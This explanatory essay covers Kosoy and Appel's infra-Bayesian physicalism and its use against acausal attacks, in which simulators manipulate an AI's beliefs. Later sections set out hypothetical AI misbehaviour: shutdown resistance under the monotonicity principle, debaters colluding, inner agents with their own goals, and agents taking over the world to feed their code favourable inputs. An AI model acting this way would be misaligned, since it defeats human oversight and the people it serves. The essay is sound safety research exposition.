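One very simple hypothesis is that the universe is a short program that runs all other programs in turn, including the agent on every possible input. Kosoy and Appel expect this hypothesis to have little influence on the agent's choices, because everything happens in such a universe whatever the agent does.

The framework deals more directly with the other complaints. The camera has no special place in physics, so a law that changed when its pixels went black would take many bits to write down. And since a physicalist agent doesn't assume its own existence, a theory that makes its existence likely has more influence on its decisions.

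The paper argues for the defence against attackers but does not prove it. Its theorems concern the bridge transform itself. One group shows that a physicalist agent, given an ordinary cartesian hypothesis, assigns each plan the same loss as a cartesian agent would. Kosoy told Filan that the paper proves no limit on how much a physicalist agent can lose while it learns.

### Could a cartesian agent learn physicalism?

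AIXI can't discover physicalism and adopt it, even though the Solomonoff prior includes every computable hypothesis. A physicalist hypothesis has to mention the agent's source code. AIXI is uncomputable and has no finite source code, so its physicalist hypothesis would be infinitely long.

A computable agent has finite code, so a hypothesis can contain a description of it. But Kosoy and Appel argue that, by their measure, an agent can be highly intelligent only if its shortest description is long. A hypothesis that contains this description therefore starts with very little weight, and the agent would need a great deal of data to accept it. Conversely, an intelligent physicalist agent gives little prior weight to the idea that it stands outside the physical world.

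Kosoy later qualified this in her interview with Filan. In what she calls Turing reinforcement learning, an agent has a computer on which it can run programs and learn from the results. That computer might be able to run a short version of the agent's own code. As a toy example, if AIXI had a computer that could tell which programs eventually stop, AIXI would be a short program on that computer, and a physicalist hypothesis could refer to AIXI briefly. Some cartesian agents might then arrive at physicalism on their own, which would reduce some of the problems, though Kosoy still sees advantages in starting with physicalism.

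Kosoy has also described a less welcome route, in which a cartesian agent could come to rely on a hypothesis that is itself a physicalist agent. This inner agent's goal is to maximize the probability that the outer agent assigns to it. It would have to be computationally simpler than the outer agent, and so less efficient. Kosoy speculates that people do physics in a similar way, which might explain why science took so long to develop.

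Kosoy thinks a cartesian AI that develops an inner physicalist could go "out of the frying pan and into the fire", because the inner physicalist might resist the simulators but would have its own goal, which need not match anything people want. She thinks two physicalists with the same goals should agree, but two that arose inside different cartesian agents would have different goals. She had not worked out a detailed example. If she is right, designers can't wait for a cartesian system to correct itself.

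### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform can show that a program is running, but never that it isn't. In the one-program example, the chance that the program is idle is at most 0.3, and it could be zero. Kosoy and Appel designed the transform this way because any description of the world might leave out finer detail, and adding that detail should only narrow the agent's uncertainty. For example, a theory of atoms may omit something smaller that runs further programs.

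As a result, if an agent that plans for the worst wants a program not to run, its worst case is always that the program is already running somewhere, and nothing the agent does can change that. Its preferences can therefore affect its choices only if they obey the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations never makes an outcome worse. Kosoy told Filan that this principle was the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework.

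If a selfish agent's only possible experiences are seeing a red room and seeing a green one, it must rank seeing neither as the worst outcome and seeing both as the best, so it can't want to avoid green rooms. More generally, death is the worst outcome for any selfish agent of this kind, which gives it a reason to resist being switched off. Extra copies of the agent can never make it worse off, and in the original version only the copy that fares best counts. For an agent that cares about the wider world, no outcome, however terrible, can be worse than the destruction of everything.

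*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity* gives a harsher example. An agent is offered a deal in which it creates a person and tortures them for a hundred years, and in return a child gets an ice cream. The post assumes that each additional identical copy of a bad experience adds less to the total harm. The agent plans for the worst, so it supposes that countless copies of this torture already exist, perhaps inside quarks, and that one more makes almost no difference. It doesn't suppose that copies of the child enjoying the ice cream already exist too, because that would be good news, so it accepts the deal.

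The post criticizes infra-Bayesianism as a whole for the principle, not just its physicalist version. Kosoy replied that the principle follows only if the agent allows that anything might be running somewhere. Physicalism includes this assumption because the assumption gives hypotheses convenient mathematical properties when the agent refines its description of the world. She suspected that learning requires those properties, but did not know.

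Kosoy and Appel list four possible responses, starting with the one they find most plausible. First, people may not be perfect physicalists, in which case explaining their preferences requires a theory of cartesian agents living in a physical universe. Second, the formalism may be wrong. Third, an agent can never be certain that death is the end, so what looks like a preference for death over suffering may be a belief about what follows death. Fourth, perhaps we should accept the strange consequences.

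They also doubt the principle would do much damage in an AI that otherwise shared its user's preferences. Such an AI would choose wrongly between the end of everything and something worse, but they think something would already have gone badly wrong if those were the only options. It might also create several separate worlds without minding that some were terrible, but it would usually have no reason to create them. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity* strongly rejects this kind of reassurance.

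Ogren's 2025 post removes the principle, using mathematics that he credits to Kosoy. He calls the original operation the "liberal" bridge transform and defines a "conservative" one. The conservative transform builds the agent's beliefs from the members of the original transform on which as little as possible is running. The agent can now conclude that a program isn't running, so it can have a reason to prevent one from running. In the one-program example, 0.3 becomes the probability that the program is idle instead of an upper limit on that probability.

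Kosoy and Appel considered a similar change in 2021. They called it a "cheap" way out and expected it to interfere with learning, because a more precise belief could then allow possibilities that a vaguer one had excluded. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* confirms in a footnote that this can happen. For example, if there is one program with two possible outputs and the world has only one physical state, an agent with no idea of the output concludes that the program isn't running. If the agent then becomes certain of the output, it concludes that the program is running, although it has learned nothing about physics.

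The change doesn't affect the comparison of description lengths, since neither version uses a bridge rule. But it leaves open whether such an agent could learn reliably enough to find the true hypothesis. Ogren considers the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining gap in the framework.

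## What a defence still needs, and what it costs

Some people doubt there is anything to defend against. They argue that if the evidence favours a simulation, a good reasoner should believe in it, and so should we.

Wyeth once held roughly this view. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, he recalls that he partly changed his mind, mostly because of an explanation by Sam Eisenstat. Solomonoff's method doesn't assume that it runs on a computer. At first it allows its observations to come from anywhere, even the inside of a star, so it assigns a low probability to their coming from a robot. We know that anything that reasons about our universe is part of it, so the robot's observations need no special explanation. The method still searches for one, and attackers can provide it.

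Wyeth compares this to an argument for God, in which it seems unlikely that you would be a thinking being instead of a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe with you in mind, and you would do well to work out what He wants. Wyeth used to assume that Solomonoff's method would reject such an argument as needlessly complicated. He now thinks the method gives it more weight than we might, though he still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice.

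The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes objected by asking Kosoy whether she would believe the attackers' story after spending years on metacosmology. If so, he argued, then on reflection she is on their side. If not, why would an equally clever AI believe it?

Kosoy replied that the conclusion depends on who is reasoning. An AI and its user can look at the same world, reason equally well and still disagree.

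The invented example from earlier shows how far the AI and the user can disagree. For the AI, the true hypothesis takes 1,300 bits and the simulation hypothesis 1,200. Suppose the user's bridge rule also takes 300 bits, so that the true hypothesis is the same length for the user. The attackers' output channel contains what the AI sees, not what the user sees, so a program that predicts the user's observations has to find the simulation in the attackers' universe and then find the user's eyes inside it. If those steps take 205 and 300 bits, the user's simulation hypothesis comes to 1,500 bits. The AI then favours the simulation by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ and the user favours the real world by a factor of 2²⁰⁰, although neither has made an error in the calculation.

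In her interview with Filan, Kosoy describes this as a failure of Aumann agreement. The economist Robert Aumann proved that if two people start with the same prior, and each one's probability for an event is common knowledge between them, then the two probabilities are equal. Two cartesian agents don't share a prior in this sense, even if their programmers gave them the same formula for one, because each agent's prior is about its own observations.

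This reply gives the user a good reason not to want such an AI, though it doesn't prove that the AI is wrong about the simulation. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy proposes that an AI is aligned if it pursues the user's goals based on the user's own beliefs. The AI can still come to know more than the user, since it can start from those beliefs and then learn from much more evidence. By this standard, an acausal attack is an alignment failure whether or not the simulation hypothesis is true, because it leads the AI to act on a hypothesis that the user would not have endorsed.

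### The agreement conjecture

Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents would not disagree in this way. She suggests five conditions under which two of them would reach compatible beliefs, however hard it is to translate between their points of view:

1. They share the same physical universe.
2. They are in close causal contact, so that each can see what the other sees.
3. Neither has a privileged location in the universe.
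4. They start from similar or compatible priors.
5. They have similar goals, though Kosoy isn't sure that this condition is necessary.

In her argument for the conjecture, an agent called Alice is much more influential than another called Bob, and simulators in some universe want to fool Alice. They have to reproduce everything she sees, including Bob, whom she observes closely, so their simulation runs Bob's code as well. A physicalist Bob looks for himself wherever his code is running. He expects to find himself in that simulation too, even though the simulators built it for Alice, so he has about as much reason as she does to believe in it.

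If Alice is the AI and Bob is its user, they no longer disagree in the invented example. Neither adds bits for a bridge rule or an output channel, so both compare 1,000 bits for real physics with 995 bits for the attackers' physics.

If the conjecture holds, the AI could still believe in a simulation, but only one that the user also has some reason to believe in. Every hypothesis the AI settled on would contain the user, in the same close contact with the AI, so an AI built to serve its user would still serve the right person. Attackers could no longer replace the user with creatures that have other values, as in the earlier story of the "mumans". But the AI and the user could still both be wrong. If both came to believe in simulators who punish disobedience, the user might want the AI to obey them.

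Kosoy has not proved the conjecture, and she concedes that the fifth condition might make the whole thing "a useless tautology". She wants the agreement theorem to guarantee that the AI will acquire the user's goals by correctly identifying the user. But if the theorem applies only to agents that already have similar goals, the guarantee holds only when the AI's goals are already similar to the user's. She sees some hope of a way out by analogy with Löb's theorem, a result in logic that allows certain programs that reason about each other to cooperate without circular reasoning.

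The conjecture also covers only physicalist agents, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* leaves open whether a human user is one. The user's prior would not exactly match the one that designers give the AI, either. Kosoy expects the two priors to differ much as two programming languages do. Enough evidence would overcome this difference if every mistake were reversible, but some are not, so the difference matters, though she thinks perhaps not critically. Attackers would look for the decisions that cannot be reversed.

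### PreDCA

Kosoy's first plan for using physicalism against attackers was PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a proposal for an AI that finds and helps the people who brought it about. The plan did not depend on agreement, because the AI would try to recognise attackers inside its hypotheses and discard the hypotheses that contain them.

The AI needs two tools for this. It uses the bridge transform to work out which programs a hypothetical universe is running, and a second tool to work out whether a program is an agent and, if so, what its goal is. In his summary of PreDCA, Martín Soto explains the second tool with a vegetable basket. Alice takes out an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato. Her goal might be to pick exactly those four things in that order, but "pick red things" fits equally well and is much simpler, so the AI prefers it. The AI then rates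 an agent as more intelligent if fewer other ways of behaving would have served its goal better.

Within each hypothesis, the AI first looks for its precursors, the agents that could have followed some policy under which the AI's source code would never have run. The AI's programmers are precursors. In a simulation hypothesis, so are the attackers, since they could have decided not to run the simulation.

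The AI must then classify precursors as benign, malign or irrelevant. Humans should count as benign, and animals and earlier AIs as irrelevant. If a precursor definitely belongs to neither group, the AI assumes it is a simulator and discards the whole hypothesis. Kosoy suggests classifying precursors by their intelligence, by the computing resources they use, and perhaps by comparison with a very rough model of the human brain.

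Finally, the AI assists the humans it has found by working out what they want under each remaining hypothesis, combining their goals, and acting on the result. One version combines the goals by a vote in which each hypothesis counts in proportion to its prior weight. The AI gains nothing by changing people's values to make them easier to satisfy, because it serves the people who existed before it could change anyone.

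The definition of a precursor doesn't work for a hypothesis that specifies that the programmers build the AI. Supposing that they didn't build it contradicts the hypothesis, so the question of what would happen then has no mathematical answer. Kosoy proposes also examining vaguer versions of each hypothesis, as long as they don't take many more bits to describe, in the hope that some of them leave the programmers' choice open.

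She later added a way to distinguish the user from the other precursors, the agents who could have prevented the AI from existing. It measures how much information about one agent's actions would reach another agent's observations, and how soon, if the first agent briefly acted at random. A user at a screen sees every character the AI prints, and the AI can watch the user through a camera. No other precursor should be in such close contact with the AI so early in its existence.

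Kosoy worries that PreDCA's definition of a precursor may have other gaps. She also had no concrete plan for the classifier, which needs knowledge from outside computer science. Another of her worries is that the AI would be hard to correct. Once it was confident about who its precursors were and what they wanted, it would defer to its users only as far as those inferred goals required.

### Soto's critique

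Soto mainly worries that PreDCA moves the difficulty of alignment instead of removing it. Alignment is hard partly because designers have to find a safe program among a vast number of possible ones. PreDCA has to search through a similarly vast number of hypotheses, and attackers can resemble humans as closely as the AI's methods allow. Keeping them out would therefore require a very precise model of human thought.

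Kosoy answered that she no longer thought the classifier was necessary, because agreement should serve the same purpose. On the broader point, she replied that a huge variety of attacks doesn't make a defence impossible. Cryptographers have protocols that resist every attack within their assumptions, without listing the attacks. Soto accepted this. But cryptographers also have precise definitions and, in many cases, proofs that breaking a protocol would require solving a problem they believe is hard. PreDCA has nothing comparable yet, so the analogy shows only that such a defence could exist.

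In the revised test for finding the user, any agent whose contact with the AI is close enough counts as a user, and the AI discards any hypothesis that contains no user or more than one. Soto also suggested that simulators might get around this test by making microscopic changes that delay the signals between the user and the AI, until only the simulators are close enough to count. Kosoy replied that the simulation has to match everything the AI can see, including the AI responding to the user responding to the AI, so attackers could hide only very small delays, which would still leave the user within the limit.

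Kosoy was more concerned that attackers might simulate the user too crudely for the AI to recognise an agent there. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that the crude copy would still have to be good enough to fool the AI indefinitely, and suggests that the test for agents could accept rough copies if necessary. But this would require a definition of a "rough copy" of an agent, which she doesn't have.

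Soto also objects that the bridge transform detects which outputs the world contains information about, not which programs the world is running. Suppose one program tries to show that a mathematical theory is consistent, another looks for a contradiction in it, and a computer runs only the first. If one program succeeds, the other must fail. The world would therefore look different if the second program had a different output, because the first program's output would have to change too. As a result, the transform counts the second program as running, even though only the first is.

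Kosoy doesn't mind this in simple cases, since she regards any program that is functionally equivalent to an uploaded human as an uploaded human too. Soto then made the second program more disturbing by having it simulate a person in a room, give them an electric shock if it finds a contradiction, and report whether they screamed. Kosoy says that running the harmless first program would not bring this person into existence, because a simulated person does many things besides screaming or staying silent, and the first program carries no information about the rest of their behaviour. The transform would count the single yes-or-no output as running, but not the person. This seems a good answer, and Soto accepted it.

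A commenter on the proposal asked whether every hidden agent has to be part of a hypothesis. A real AI can't check all its hypotheses by brute force, so it needs shortcuts for revising them. An agent with its own goals could arise in those shortcuts, where filtering the hypotheses wouldn't find it. Kosoy answers that the AI should use a learning algorithm that people have proved, or at least have good reason to conjecture, will converge on the correct hypothesis, rather than shortcuts that merely seem to work. That would meet the objection, but it makes PreDCA depend on a theory of learning that nobody has completed.

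### Cheaper defences

Several people have proposed something simpler than all this machinery. One idea is an "atheist prior", which gives no weight to any hypothesis that contains simulators. But someone has to specify which hypotheses those are. The attackers' universe is a short program, and its description doesn't mention simulators, because they appear only after the program has run for a very long time. When a commenter on his summary seemed to suggest assuming simulations away, Soto said he would be glad to have such an assumption, but asked how anyone would specify which reality counts as a simulation. The discarding step in PreDCA is in effect an atheist prior, with a simulator defined as a precursor that is neither human, animal nor an earlier AI. Much of the machinery is there to make that definition usable.

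Byrnes proposed shaping the AI's motives instead of its prior. Designers would train the AI to dislike rethinking its whole worldview on the basis of arguments about who or where it is. When it had a reason to think about such things, for instance because a task required some philosophy, it would stop and ask its overseers, whose answers would refine its idea of what to avoid. Byrnes accepted that this might not be good enough for an eventual superintelligence, but he thought it might be enough for a superhuman AI that people use as a stepping stone.

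Kosoy can imagine training of this kind but calls it "not trivial". She and Byrnes disagree more deeply about how much designers can control. Byrnes doubts that programmers will be able to choose the form of an AI's hypotheses, and notes that human genes don't appear to build in one kind of bridge rule rather than another. Kosoy replies that programmers write specific code, which works well for some hypotheses and badly for others, so they do control which hypotheses the AI can use. Her reply suits an AI designed around explicit hypotheses, but it is less convincing for a neural network, which develops its picture of the world during training, in a form its designers didn't choose.

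A commenter under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suggested that a better decision theory might be enough. Attackers simulate the AI only because they expect it to give in, so if it never gives in, they have no reason to simulate it and the simulation hypothesis loses its support. Another commenter objected that the AI has to use its beliefs to recognise the situation. Under a malign hypothesis, its model of the world starts to predict that most of the available actions will end in disaster. The AI doesn't see this as blackmail, and it can't set the prediction aside without some other belief to rely on. The first commenter wanted the AI to reason about what attackers would do if it ignored them, but had no formal account of that reasoning, and the two did not agree.

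Another suggestion in the same discussion is to limit both the length and the running time of the programs that the predictor considers. The predictor can then run on a computer and keep a version of Solomonoff's guarantee against making too many errors. But the time limit would usually exclude programs that simulate our universe, because they need an enormous amount of computing. The predictor would have to rely on a program that needs less computing and happens to predict well. A critic pointed out that this program might have goals of its own and could wait as long as it liked before making a false prediction. The commenter who suggested the limits was content with any predictor that worked well, and thought the guarantee would keep its predictions accurate. But this guarantee, like the original, wouldn't rule out a single disastrous error.

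### The effect on other safety methods

Physicalism can make an AI more dangerous. Kosoy found that several well-known AI safety methods become much less safe when the AI is a physicalist, because a physicalist's goals concern which computations the universe runs. Instead of wanting to receive certain observations, as an ordinary agent does, a physicalist wants its code to run somewhere with those observations as input, and with enough power it can arrange that directly.

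One such method is steep time discounting, in which designers make an AI care much more about the near future than the distant future, so that a long and dangerous plan isn't worth the wait. But a physicalist agent doesn't care when a program runs in physical time. Its "near future" is its code running on short histories of observations, so it could spend a century taking over the world and then run its code on whatever short histories it liked best.

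Debate is another method, in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Each wants the other to lose, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The monotonicity principle, under which running more computations never makes an outcome worse, rules out such a contest. If one debater's gain were always the other's loss, an extra computation could not help either without hurting the other, which the principle forbids, so neither could care about anything. Kosoy expects the debaters to cooperate instead, by taking over the world and then running each debater's code with the input "I won the debate".

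Methods that train an AI to forecast events or imitate people have a similar weakness. The AI's best strategy would be to take control and run itself on inputs that show it making perfect forecasts. The weakness affects iterated distillation and amplification, a plan for building capable AI by repeatedly training it to imitate a person assisted by earlier versions of the AI.

Ogren's version of physicalism drops the monotonicity principle, so two agents could again have opposite goals, which would weaken the argument about debate. But each debater would still gain by taking over and running its own code with the winning input. The other two examples don't seem to need the principle.

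Kosoy concludes that using physicalism to stop acausal attacks is counterproductive for most safety methods. Physicalism helps only if the AI also learns what people value, as in PreDCA, so that its goal is no longer to run its own code on favourable inputs. If acausal attacks are a serious problem, she thinks approaches without value learning "might be doomed". But as she pointed out years earlier, an AI that has to learn human values is the easiest to mislead about whose values to learn. Her plan therefore relies heavily on the AI identifying its user correctly.

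### Computational superimitation

PreDCA has since become computational superimitation, which Kosoy called physicalist superimitation in 2023. "Superimitation" means inferring another agent's goals from its behaviour and pursuing them much more effectively than that agent could. The AI might do this by running computations faster than the user, or by running ones the user can't.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a procedure in which the AI identifies all the agents in each hypothesis and picks out the user. If it finds no user, or more than one, it discards the hypothesis. Otherwise, it infers the user's goals, using only the user's life before the AI began to influence them. It then chooses the policy with the best expected result across the remaining hypotheses, judging each result by the goals of the user in that hypothesis. The simplest version does not allow acausal trade, so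 an optional further step has the possible users from different hypotheses bargain with one another, starting from that policy.

The procedure no longer sorts precursors into humans and aliens. Its protection against acausal attacks comes mainly from the agreement conjecture, so the procedure depends on physicalism even more than PreDCA did. It also uses physicalism to detect agents and to trace the contact between the user and the AI. The framework is now called "formal computational realism". Kosoy now considers the problem with the monotonicity principle apparently solved.

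The remaining difficulty is how to treat the user. If people are physicalists, the AI can be one too, and the conjecture might apply directly. If people are cartesian agents, the AI has to translate their goals into physicalist ones. Under the original monotonicity principle, that translation would lose any wish that certain computations should not run. Kosoy has also sketched a "transcartesian" AI, which would reason from the user's point of view instead of its own. This would give up some of physicalism's neutrality in the user's favour. She describes the idea as very early-stage.

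Kosoy and Appel work on this theory as the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an application for money to hire a third researcher, Kosoy names physicalist superimitation as one candidate for a safe design. At that point, the group was mainly studying how learners exploit structure in the world, how agents reason about their own thinking, and how several agents learn together. Physicalism builds on the second of these, but Kosoy doesn't mention the agreement conjecture in the application.

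In a 2026 discussion, a critic hoped that Kosoy and Appel would not decide on their own that they had solved alignment and then build a superintelligence. Kosoy replied that she hopes to build one based on computational superimitation or a successor to it, but only after the theory is much more developed and the group has tested its assumptions extensively, both mathematically and on scaled-down models. Even then, she would go ahead only if other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to coordinate on a pause. She said CORAL would support a global moratorium that applied to its own work, but without one it would not promise to wait for other researchers to agree.
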